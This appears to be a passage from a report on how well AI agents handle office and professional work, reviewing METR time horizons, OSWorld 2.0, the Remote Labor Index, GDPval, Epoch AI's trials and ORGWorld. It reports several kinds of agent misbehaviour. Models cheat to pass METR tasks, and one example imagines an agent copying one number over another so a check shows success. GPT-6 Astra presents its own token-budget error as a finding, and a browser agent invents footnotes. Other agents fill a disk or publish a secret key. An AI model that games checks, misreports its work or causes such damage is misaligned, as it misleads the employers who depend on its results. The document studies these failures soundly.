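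METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The 11.3-hour figure is the most useful to an employer, because work produced by cheating is usually worthless. But it may understate what the model can do when it has no shortcut. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats, so the horizon partly depends on that wording. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says this changed none of its conclusions.

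Office work allows similar shortcuts. An agent that has to make the purchasing system and the IT register agree could copy one number over the other. A program that compared the two would report success, even though Harlow would still send the wrong invoice.

### What a horizon means for an employer

The hours in a horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, not how long an agent can run. An agent is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. The hours also refer to a single connected piece of work. METR says that a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or agents could split them. By the same reasoning, a year of weekly payroll checks is a short task repeated 52 times, and an agent's horizon is little evidence of whether it will remember to do the next one.

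A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's task times also come from people who know the field but have never seen the project. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that, on a small set of METR's internal coding jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the agents' success rates matched the contractors' times. If the same applied to the Harlow renewal, which takes an experienced coordinator six hours, it might count as a 30-hour task. Under the constant-hazard model, the agent with a 16-hour horizon would then succeed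 27% of the time instead of 77%.

The tasks are also much tidier than most office work, since each is self-contained and has a clear definition of success. METR scored its longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but performance improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. In later work, METR found that performance drops substantially when graders judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

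Time horizons in other fields show similar exponential growth from very different starting points, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If an agent had a 12-hour horizon in software and one a hundred times shorter in some kind of administrative work, it would succeed half the time at administrative tasks that take a person about seven minutes.

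Critics often ask for a 99% horizon, since few employers would accept work that fails half the time. METR replies that measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. If bugs made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent would never reach 99%. METR adds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher reliability to do the same. This is a fair argument about the rate of growth, but a company deciding whether an agent should run its payroll also needs to know how long the 99% horizon is now, and nobody has measured that.

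*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a harsher criticism. It compares horizon estimates with data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use on their own work. At 80% success, Naam finds, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. But METR did not measure these horizons itself. Naam's source inferred them from the models' scores on another capability index. The comparison also sets benchmark tasks against real projects, and METR itself says the two differ. The newcomer effect could explain a factor of 5 to 18 if it carries over from METR's coding jobs. Messier work and errors in converting index scores to horizons would have to account for the rest.

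METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did less well on tasks that depend on judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks concern research, but as with much organisational work, there is no automatic test of whether an agent has done them well.

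### OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, is closer to the coordinator's weekly work. Agents carry out its 108 tasks on a simulated desktop with 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, and Claude Opus 4.7 needed 318 tool calls on average. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent has to follow a PDF guide, find the right amounts among receipts and bank charges, and recover missing employee details from an old report. A new email changes the task while the agent is working, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user.

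The test checks the final state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. Its results give the share of tasks completed in full and a partial score based on the checkpoints met. At launch the best system, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of tasks in full and had a partial score of 54.8%. The unfinished tasks must have averaged about 43%, so the agent typically fell well short of finishing them. Running the agent cost about $72 per task, or roughly $350 for each task completed.

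On an updated version of the original OSWorld, whose median task takes a person about two minutes, the same model scored 83.5%. Length explains part of the drop. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take people under 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of those lasting 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any of the longer ones. (Each group contains few tasks, so the exact percentages are rough.)

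But length can't be the whole explanation, because even the shorter tasks went badly. METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6 implies that it would complete roughly three-quarters of 1.6-hour software tasks, whereas the newer Opus 4.8 completed a fifth of these desktop tasks. Strict scoring probably contributes to the gap, but the bigger reason seems to be that the agents had to find information nobody had given them and keep it up to date. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that they handled individual clicks and commands well, but forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the work, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped final checks. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing errors, so they missed most of the benefit of self-correction.

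Some of the mistakes would also have done damage outside the task. One agent noticed that the computer had about 398 MB of disk space left, then downloaded 372 MB of audio and filled the disk. Another published a code repository with a secret access key in it.

The tasks aren't a representative sample of office work. A small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of them, drawing on tutorials, online discussions and their own experience. More than 40% of the tasks belong to research, education and creative production. Only ten change while the agent works, and only six require it to consult the user, so the test covers interruptions and missing requirements less than the expense claim might suggest.

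Newer models do better, though by less than a comparison with the 20.6% at launch implies. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, at about 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol 65.7%, at about 75 minutes. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard lists Sol's 65.7% as a partial score on an offline subset of the tasks, and Tabbit, which reproduces details of OpenAI's results table, reports the same labels for Astra. The closest launch figure is therefore the partial score of 54.8%, although that comes from the full set of tasks.

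OpenAI's figure doesn't show how many tasks Astra finished, but a separate run by Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark, allows a rough estimate. According to Steel.dev, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 27.3% of tasks in full in that run and had a partial score of 62.7%, so it averaged about 49% on the tasks it didn't finish. If Astra also earned about half the credit on its unfinished tasks, its partial score of 72.6% would mean it completed about 45% of all tasks. If it earned 60% on the unfinished ones, it would have completed only about 32%.

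## Tests on commissioned professional projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can finish commissioned work, such as a floor plan, to the standard a client needs, whereas OSWorld 2.0 gives partial credit for unfinished work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations for AI models, built the index from 240 real freelance projects. When it came out in October 2025, the best agent's work was at least as good as the freelancer's on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%.

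### Where the projects come from

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of past work from 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork, a platform where clients hire people for individual jobs. They paid an average of $41 per sample, collected 550 projects and kept 240 after several rounds of checking. A minority of those 240 came from other sources. Each project has a written brief, the input files and the professional's finished work.

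The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including architecture, animation, game development, data analysis and translation. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects, of up to 450 hours or $22,500, raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. Altogether the projects represent over 6,000 hours of work worth about $144,000. The professionals reported these times and prices themselves and often rounded them.

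### One project from brief to verdict

One client wanted to redesign an apartment. The input files include a scan of the official floor plan, a close-up of the bathroom plan, photographs and some extra measurements. The agent has to produce six furniture layouts and three bathroom designs, each design with a 3D model and realistic images from at least three angles. It also has to draw plans of the lighting, toilet installation, electrical outlets and floor finishes for the best layout, and trace the scanned plan as a clean technical drawing. Brand and Burnham report that the professional took 22 hours.

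The brief leaves little to guess. It lists the use of each numbered room, sets a minimum size for the images, mentions a door to the veranda that the agent might otherwise miss, and leaves the wiring circuits to the electrician. It also specifies that the agent must convert metric measurements into feet and inches.

In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety published three AI models' attempts. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. Claude Fable 5 produced the most accurate floor plan and the most detailed 3D model, but the Center judged that a client still wouldn't accept its work.

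Each grader reads the brief, looks through the input files and compares the agent's work with the professional's in a web viewer. The grader gives the agent's work a 1 if a reasonable client would reject it, a 2 if it is acceptable and fulfils the brief as well as the professional's, and a 3 if it is also better overall. A 2 or a 3 counts as a pass. Three people grade each project independently, and the majority decides. The graders don't use a rubric, because in early trials some design work met every listed requirement but still fell below professional standards.

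The graders' 94.4% agreement rate is weak evidence of reliable grading. Nearly everything failed in 2025, and two graders who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree 94% of the time. The developers made two more informative checks. They re-examined every pass, and two of them regraded work from 50 random projects and found none that the graders had wrongly failed. That result is still compatible with an error rate of up to 5.8%, more than twice the best agent's score at the time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as agents improved, because glaring errors had made most of the work easy to reject.

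Brand and Burnham asked how the developers keep graders from judging on looks alone. One way is to train graders, using videos and documents, to think like a paying client, watch for common AI faults, and forgive minor flaws that the professional's version shares. But graders spent an average of only 11.4 minutes on each comparison, and in that time they could easily miss a wrong dimension on one of the apartment's technical plans.

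### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The scores up to July 2026 in the table below match Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The last score comes from the launch of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The project counts are calculated from the percentages.

| Date | Agent | Projects passed, out of 240 | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 6 | 2.5% |
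| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 99 | 41.3% |

Press reports in July gave Fable 5 a rate of 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the developers had evaluated only 218 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. A rate of 16.1% corresponds to 35 passes out of 218, and 15.8% to 38 out of 240, so 15.8% appears to be the later, complete figure. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), the two figures are close partly because the missing projects were spread evenly across fields and difficulty levels.

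As the models improved, the agents were also given more time, tools and money. In the first round, agents typically had one hour per project and spent no more than $30. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and, when the project needed one, a powerful graphics processor. The Center for AI Safety had also added a second agent to the scaffold to review the work as a demanding client would and send it back for revision. Each project had a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more.

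Better conditions alone made little difference at first. Claude Opus 4.5 passed only 3.75% of projects, although Brand and Burnham report that it already had much more time and software than the original agents. In July, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had the critic and the 24-hour limit but passed projects at about half of Fable 5's rate or less. Most of Fable 5's lead therefore probably came from the model, although its larger budget may have allowed extra rounds of revision.

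The causes of the increase from July to November are harder to separate. Scale Labs does the human grading for the index, and the developers chose the scaffolds for the July runs. A different scaffold, a larger budget or different graders could account for part of the rise to 41.3%, which Fable 5.2 scored at its high effort setting. That is roughly double the rate of the next models in the same table, where Anthropic puts Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 21% each. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the rise, because the 95% intervals would be about 12–21% for Fable 5 and 35–48% for Fable 5.2 if the 240 projects were a random sample of similar work.

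### What the automation rate is worth in money

The automation rate counts every project equally, whatever its price. The six projects that Manus passed in 2025 were worth $1,720, only 1.2% of the total value. To put a price on progress, Mazeika and colleagues calculate how much cheaper the whole set of projects becomes if clients use an agent wherever its work is acceptable and costs less. They call this autoflation:

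$$\text{autoflation}=1-\frac{\sum_i \min(H_i,\,A_i)}{\sum_i H_i}$$

Here $H_i$ is the professional's price for project $i$, and $A_i$ is the cost of the cheapest acceptable result from an agent, or infinity if no agent produced one.

This formula leaves out the money clients spend on failed attempts. As with delegation measured in hours, trying the agent first saves money on average only if an attempt costs less than the professional's price multiplied by the agent's chance of success.

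If Fable 5 used its full $150 on every project and was equally likely to succeed whatever the project's price, trying it before hiring a professional would save money only on projects worth more than about $950. With Fable 5.2's success rate and the same spending, the threshold would drop to about $360, below the average price of $633 but well above the median of $200. Counting the time the client spends checking the work would raise both thresholds, particularly since a real client has no finished professional version to compare it with.

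### Why agents fail and what has improved

For the 2025 agents, Mazeika and colleagues sorted the graders' written explanations from about 400 evaluations. Of the results, 45.6% were of poor quality, 35.7% had missing parts, 17.6% contained corrupted or unusable files, and 14.8% were inconsistent from one file to another. Some results had several of these faults. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes. In another case, the same house looked different in each view. None of the four categories covers misunderstanding what the client wanted, as one would expect with such complete briefs.

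Agents' early successes were mostly in sound and image work, such as making effects for a retro video game, separating vocals from accompaniment, and designing logos and advertisements. Agents also did well at writing reports and coding interactive charts.

By July, agents had visibly improved in some of the fields where they had been weak. The Center for AI Safety describes smoother animation that was better synchronised with the voiceover, more accurate floor plans and more detailed 3D models. In one project, the client wanted an existing engagement ring redrawn with a different stone. Fable 5's version was far better than earlier ones, but its prongs were crudely rounded. These observations come from three example projects, so they don't show how much the pass rate rose in each field.

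Agents are also poor judges of this kind of work. To save on human graders, the Center built an automated judge, an agent that opens the professional's and the AI's versions in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The Center adjusted the judge to match the human pass rate on four earlier models, which was 3.3% overall. On newer models, the judge was far too lenient. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human graders passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human graders passed 8.3%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order.

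The Center attributes the inflation to the same weakness that limits the agents' own work. To expose GPT-5.5's bathroom picture, for example, a reviewer has to open the 3D project and inspect the shapes in it. This is a reason for employers to be wary of using one agent to approve another's work, since a reviewer that could catch last year's obvious failures may miss most of the subtler ones this year.

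The July results also conflict with the assumption behind METR's time horizons that longer tasks are harder for agents. Across the index, the pass rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional needed increased. The models still couldn't transcribe music or playtest a game, which can be quick for a skilled person, but they took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. In such a mixed set of work, the kind of task matters more than its length, so an employer can't use a horizon measured on software to predict which commissions an agent will complete.

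### Three other designs

OpenAI's GDPval uses tasks written for the test instead of past commissions. Brand and Burnham explain that OpenAI began with the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP, picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on computers, and had experts write 30 tasks for each. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote from a price list, in line with World Health Organization standards. In another, a government service representative has to answer an email about a retirement savings plan. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average. Experts compare the agent's result with a human's and pick the better one or declare a tie.

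By February 2026, experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work in 60% of comparisons and called another 14% ties. Newer models have probably raised the combined 74%. The standard GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval at its highest effort setting, but only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index at medium effort. The effort settings are unlikely to explain such a large gap. A more likely reason is that GDPval tasks mostly end in a document or a spreadsheet, which language models handle far better than 3D models and video.

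GDPval is also somewhat easier than it looks because agents can use the web and about 5% of its tasks are set at a date that has since passed. One task is to analyse the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period were still in the future, but an agent can now look up what happened.

Agents' Last Exam has over 1,500 tasks across 55 occupations and uses code to check the results. This makes grading cheap and repeatable, and an attractive image can't sway the score. But every task needs an outcome that a program can verify, so the method suits reconciling an account better than replying tactfully to an angry supplier. At launch, agents scored zero on the hardest tier, though such results can go out of date within months, as the first scores on the Remote Labor Index did.

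AA-Briefcase better reflects how tasks in organisational work depend on one another. Its tasks belong to projects that span several weeks and contain thousands of files, so an agent has to find the few relevant files and keep its work consistent with earlier work. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Opus 5.5 leads Fable 5.2 by 1,800 points to 1,785 in the test's head-to-head ranking, although Fable 5.2 meets the written requirements more often. If the ranking uses the common scale on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, the two models are nearly level, with Opus 5.5 expected to win about 52% of direct comparisons.

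Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 nearly tie here, even though Fable 5.2 has twice the automation rate on the Remote Labor Index and costs twice as much per token. Its large advantage on commissioned projects seems to shrink or disappear in work with many documents. Franzen notes that Anthropic itself recommends Opus 5.5 for most knowledge work. A head-to-head ranking doesn't show how often a professional would accept either model's work.

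### What a complete brief leaves out

The developers make broad claims for the Remote Labor Index. Scale AI says it chose freelance work because this gives the clearest view of what agents can do on their own. The Center for AI Safety says the rising scores directly measure how fast remote work is being automated. Mazeika and colleagues note that when electronic calculators replaced people who calculated for a living, those people could retrain for jobs that calculators couldn't do. They argue that an AI that could do all current remote work would probably have enough general skill to take over new jobs as well.

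Brand and Burnham reply that the index covers much less than its name suggests. Its projects are self-contained, like GDPval's tasks. The agent gets everything it needs and little else, and works without considering a company's policies, processes or strategy. Removing confidential details probably makes the material even simpler. Brand and Burnham grant that clean instructions are more realistic for freelancing than for office work, since freelancers usually know little about the client's business.

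Some of this clarity comes from hindsight, because the professional supplied the brief and input files after finishing the work. Reviewers asked for anything missing, then arranged every brief under the same three headings. The brief could therefore include the answer to any question that the freelancer had to ask halfway through. The agents' instructions included the sentence "Do not ask any questions." The developers also told graders to ignore any features of the professional's version that the brief didn't mention.

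If the developers prepared the Harlow renewal in this way, the agent would receive both licence lists, the names of the eighteen people who had left, the approval rules and the deadline for giving notice. It would have to subtract one number from another and write a memo and a letter. Before the test began, the developers would already have found out what the manager meant, discovered why the lists disagreed and noticed the deadline.

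The choice of projects also removes coordination. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires a team, contact with the client, access to the client's live systems or a wait before anyone can judge the result. This ruled out all of Upwork's project management, human resources and customer service categories. Virtual assistance and bookkeeping, which are even closer to the coordinator's job, are also absent from the final set. Of the six organisational conditions that Barres and colleagues list, only dependence between pieces of work remains to any great extent. The developers acknowledge that an agent with a perfect score could still do worse than people at the kinds of work they excluded.

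APEX-Agents reproduces a little of the clutter of real work by placing duplicate files and unrelated, half-finished projects around each task. Simulated workplaces such as ORGWorld are designed to reproduce more of it.

### Where the index is harder than office work

A low score on the Remote Labor Index can also make agents look worse at office work than they are. More than half of the index's fields involve visual design, 3D models, video, games or sound. For example, an agent producing five animations of earbuds has to operate graphical software and judge movement and lighting by eye. The coordinator works with text, tables and messages, which are much easier for a language model to read and check.

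The software also makes the work harder for agents. Brand and Burnham point out that standard programs such as Photoshop don't run on the agents' Linux machines, so the agents have to use less capable alternatives. A professional with the right program might find the same job considerably easier.

The selection of projects also put the agents at a disadvantage. The developers excluded content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects, so including them would have shown little about differences between models. This is sensible for a benchmark, but the automation rate is therefore not an estimate of the share of all freelance work that agents could do. To pass, an agent must also produce a complete set of files as good as the professional's, whereas in an office its rough draft can be useful even if a colleague has to spend twenty minutes finishing it.

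An organisation therefore can't use 41.3% to estimate how much of its own work an agent could take over. An agent may reconcile accounts well even if it fails to model an engagement ring, or design an excellent bathroom without ever asking who has to approve the cost. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including Fable 5.2, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on Epoch AI's own tasks.

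## An organisation tests agents on its own work

During 2026 the research institute Epoch AI repeatedly tried to hand its own work to agents. Its staff write research reports, design charts and build interactive data tools, and they judged the agents' results by the standards they apply to each other's work. In October the best agents met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch AI would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

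### Three tasks from one researcher's job

In the first attempt, in February 2026, Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, picked three tasks, mostly from his own work, and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get an agent to do it. He did this because models had already matched experts on GDPval, yet AI's effect on the economy was still modest (Epoch AI, *How close is AI to taking my job?*, 2026). He suspected that benchmarks favour tidy tasks, since testers need to grade them quickly and often.

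One task was to rebuild the web page for GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of automation, which has more than forty parameters that visitors can change. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the academic paper, the original page and a description of every graph. It soon produced a working website that looked good, but many of the site's predictions were far from the real model's, and it left out a feature for comparing different settings.

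Ho also asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article he had already published, about how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. The model had the survey data and several recent articles as a guide to style. Its first draft had no graphs or links and left out some of the survey's questions. It also included an unsupported claim that forecasters had underestimated progress in cybersecurity because the public paid less attention to it. Ho sent back about forty comments over two rounds. The model added graphs and links but introduced new errors, and Ho decided it would be easier to rewrite the article from scratch.

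The agents did worst on the dullest task, publishing a finished article. Ho copies the article from Google Docs to the institute's website and the newsletter service Substack, replaces the tables with screenshots and re-enters the footnotes by hand. This takes about two hours. Claude, working through a browser, couldn't select the whole document and started copying it block by block. After a restart, it scrolled down the page and read the text from one screenshot after another. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, copied the main text but left out some footnotes and made up the rest. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

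Ho then forecast when an agent would do each task well enough for him to use the result:

| Task | Chance of success by the end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the web page | 10% | late 2027 |
| Write the article, with two rounds of comments | 5% | late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish the article | 10% | mid-2028 |

The forecasts rest on different amounts of evidence. For the web page, Ho extrapolated METR's time horizons, expecting them to double twice during 2026, from about six hours to about a day. They grew faster than that at first. For publishing, Ho noted that horizons on visual computer work were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures, so a five-hour horizon could shrink to three minutes. For the article, Ho had no trend to extrapolate. Ho found writing it easier than building the web page but expected agents to take longer to learn it, because AI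 companies earn more from coding and can measure good code more easily than good prose.

Ho didn't expect to be out of a job by 2029, even if all three forecasts came true. The tasks are only part of the job, and when an agent takes over one part, people spend more time on the others. If a model wrote better podcast questions than the staff, for example, the host would still have to ask good follow-up questions during the recording. For a handful of years after agents could do large parts of the current job, Ho expected to spend more time managing them and doing work that is hard to explain to them.

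### The October study

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) turned this trial into a larger test, the Epoch Automation Reports. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), six leading models each attempted 11 tasks based on the institute's work. The tasks covered five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the context a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

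The agents therefore had to find much of what they needed, whereas a project in the Remote Labor Index comes with a complete brief. The rubric for each task listed what Epoch AI would require of an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could safely leave the task to the agent.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for first, at 65%. The leading closed models, available only through the companies that own them, did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. Models with freely downloadable weights struggled even with this work. All the models had trouble with open-ended work, such as designing an informative experiment or interpreting its results. This fits the order of Ho's forecasts, in which the web page came first and the article last.

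### A setup error reported as a finding

In one task, the agent GPT-6 Astra had to carry out a pilot experiment on other AI models and set a token budget, a cap on how much text a model may produce in one run. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a low cap can stop them before they reach the answer. Astra set the budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

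An error like this can produce wrong but believable results. Suppose the models would have solved 60% of the problems with a large enough budget. If the interrupted runs were typical, the measured success rate would be 47%. But harder problems usually need more reasoning, so the budget would probably have interrupted more of those runs. The results would then seem to show that the models fail at hard problems, which many readers would accept without checking the settings.

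A pilot experiment is mainly meant to expose faults in the setup before the full experiment. A fifth of the runs were blank, which gave Astra the evidence it needed, but it drew the wrong conclusion. In the Harlow renewal, the equivalent would be an agent that sends its approval requests to an old address and reports that the finance director is slow to reply.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents made related mistakes. Researchers took the questions behind their own unpublished papers and graded agents' attempts at them. The agents proposed directions that impressed the researchers, then quickly abandoned them because of results from poor or synthetic data. They also stopped with less than half their budget spent and hours left to work. Their own reviews identified many of the faults the researchers later found, but the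 agents didn't come up with good ways to fix them. The test covered only two papers, and the researchers rejected both of the agents' versions.

### The overcrowded chart

Fable 5.1 failed in a different way when Epoch AI asked it to design a graphic. It had many examples of the institute's style, but it crammed so much information into the chart that the main point was hard to see. A designer at the institute produced a clean, simple chart for the same task.

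This was partly a problem of missing requirements. The agent had to infer a rule about what to leave out from finished charts, which don't show what their designers considered and cut. To fix the agent's chart, someone has to decide what readers need to see and remove the rest, rather than just correct a wrong number. That is already a large part of the designer's work.

### Why 65% of a rubric is not 65% of the labour

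Hong and colleagues warn that the agents may have met the easier requirements. A rubric score doesn't show how much work is left. In research design, for example, the agents could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

Suppose an assignment takes a person ten hours and has 20 equally weighted requirements, and an agent meets 13 of them. If those 13 would have taken the person 12 minutes each, the agent has done 2.6 hours of work and left 7.4 for the person. Briefing the agent and checking its work take another two hours, so the person spends 9.4 hours on the assignment and saves only 6% of the original time.

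The same score can also mean a large time saving. If the seven missed requirements are faults such as missing labels and broken links, which take five minutes each to fix, the person spends about 2.6 hours in total, including briefing and checking, and saves 74% of the time.

Mistakes made early in the work usually take more effort to fix. Changing Astra's token budget would take a minute, but someone would then have to rerun the experiment, redo the analysis and rewrite the conclusions, which could include parts that had met their requirements the first time. If the reviewer would rather start again, as Ho did with the article, the agent has added time to the task instead of saving it. The delegation inequality assumes this outcome for every failure that a reviewer catches.

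### When a task leaves the test

Epoch AI removed one task from the test because AI did it well enough. Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and the institute now partly automates this step in its daily work.

Hong and colleagues expect other tasks to follow as agents reach the 100% threshold, and think this helps explain why AI's economic effects have lagged behind its benchmark scores. An agent could improve for years without taking over a task, then take it over soon after its work becomes acceptable. But the basic chart example suggests the threshold is less sharp. The institute began using the agent when the agent succeeded most of the time, and automated the step only partly. That is reasonable for a simple chart, because a colleague can usually spot a bad one quickly and ask for another.

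Removing solved tasks also affects the results. If the chart task had stayed in as a twelfth task with a perfect score, the average would have risen only from 65% to about 68%, but Epoch AI could no longer have reported that every result needed revision. Epoch AI's *Researcher, Evaluations*, a job advertisement for someone to lead tests of this kind, lists updating the tasks as AI improves among the duties. Updating keeps the test difficult, but average scores could then stay level while agents take over more of the institute's work, so the list of removed tasks may eventually be more informative than the score.

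### The November round

Epoch AI published another round on 17 November, this time including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong found that even the two models with the highest scores on the institute's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, fell short of its standard for an employee, as did the other four. (This is a judgment on each model as a whole, so it doesn't rule out acceptable work on individual tasks.)

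The new models were considerably stronger on the index. Fable 5.1 had scored 166 in October, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record 174 for Fable 5.2. The two figures may not be exactly comparable, because Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a change in the index's method on 4 November. Fable 5.2 had also far outscored Fable 5 on the Remote Labor Index. An employer who looked only at those two measures might have expected at least one model to meet the standard. However, a pass-or-fail verdict doesn't show how close the models came, so they may have improved a great deal since October and still failed.

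### Real standards and few tasks

The design's main strength is that the graders know what the work is for and, because they have to publish the result, have good reason to look more closely than an outsider would. An outside grader with 11 minutes might have accepted Astra's finding about the models, or admired how much information Fable 5.1 had fitted into its chart.

The same familiarity can also bias the grades. Staff who have done a task may mark down an unfamiliar but sound approach, and they may know or recognise that the work is an agent's. Some may dislike the idea that an agent could do their job. Epoch AI could test for this by mixing agents' work with new employees' work and removing the names, though a distinctive style might still reveal which work is the agents'.

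People's first attempts often need revision too. Ho says his own articles usually get many helpful comments before publication. The October agents had one attempt and no comments, while the rubric described work that was ready to use. A capable new employee working alone under the same conditions might also have scored below 100%, so it is fairer to compare the agents with that employee than with a perfect score.

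Eleven tasks is also a very small sample. An agent that fails all 11 could still have a true success rate as high as 24% on similar tasks, at the 95% confidence limit. If an agent's scores typically vary by about 20 points from task to task, the standard error of its average is about six points, so Fable 5.1 and Astra could differ in ability despite their tied scores.

The results may also not apply to other organisations. Epoch AI is a small research institute that does much of its work in the agents' weaker areas, such as research design and graphics. A company that mostly processes invoices might find agents more useful. On the other hand, Epoch AI's staff can work fully remotely, so the institute probably has more of its knowledge in documents and messages that agents can read than a company where people settle things in person.

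None of the October study's five areas covers the coordinator's kind of work, such as publishing articles (the chore that went worst in Ho's trial), following up requests, or keeping records consistent from week to week. The agents also worked without human help, so the study couldn't test whether they would ask a colleague the right question or notice when a colleague needed something from them.

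## Tests in simulated workplaces

The coordinator depends on colleagues who hold information, reply late and need things in return. The agents in the Remote Labor Index and in Epoch AI's study had no colleagues. Other researchers have added them by building simulated workplaces, which are artificial companies with software, documents and language models playing the staff.

TheAgentCompany, an early example from December 2024, placed agents in a simulated software company with its own websites, code repositories and chat, and gave them 175 tasks. Some tasks required information from simulated colleagues, and checkpoints gave partial credit for unfinished work. *WorkWorlds* points out that each task set up or reset its own environment, so a mistake on one task couldn't affect the next. Newer tests keep an agent working on several duties in the same company.

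### A working day in ORGWorld

*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tests whether an agent can get through a full day of organisational work correctly without supervision. The benchmark consists of 56 simulated companies, each with one nine-hour working day, nine business systems, a handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. The agent has routine duties and runs a project that involves several departments. Only colleagues can complete the project's subtasks, so the agent has to coordinate with them while keeping up with its other duties and with new tasks and events that arrive during the day.

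ORGWorld's handbook contains 29 documents, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). Following company rules is difficult enough that a separate benchmark, Surge AI's *HANDBOOK.md Agents*, tests it by having agents work from a 100-page handbook.

Programs check the business outcomes, the timing and whether the agent took any prohibited action. Each day counts as a single task, which the agent either passes or fails.

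Claude Fable 5.2 solved 39 of the 56 days (69.6%), and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 31 (55.4%). Of the other 16 models, 13 solved fewer than 20%. Because there were only 56 days, the 95% interval for Fable 5.2 is wide, from about 57% to 80%.

Strict scoring exaggerates the differences between models. Suppose a day contains 20 duties and an agent's chance of getting each one right is independent of the others. An agent that gets 98.2% of its duties right will finish 70% of days without a mistake, while one that gets 92% right will finish only 19%. A model near the bottom of the ranking may therefore do most of its work properly. The difference would still matter to an employer, because over a week of 100 duties the first agent would make about two mistakes and the second about eight.

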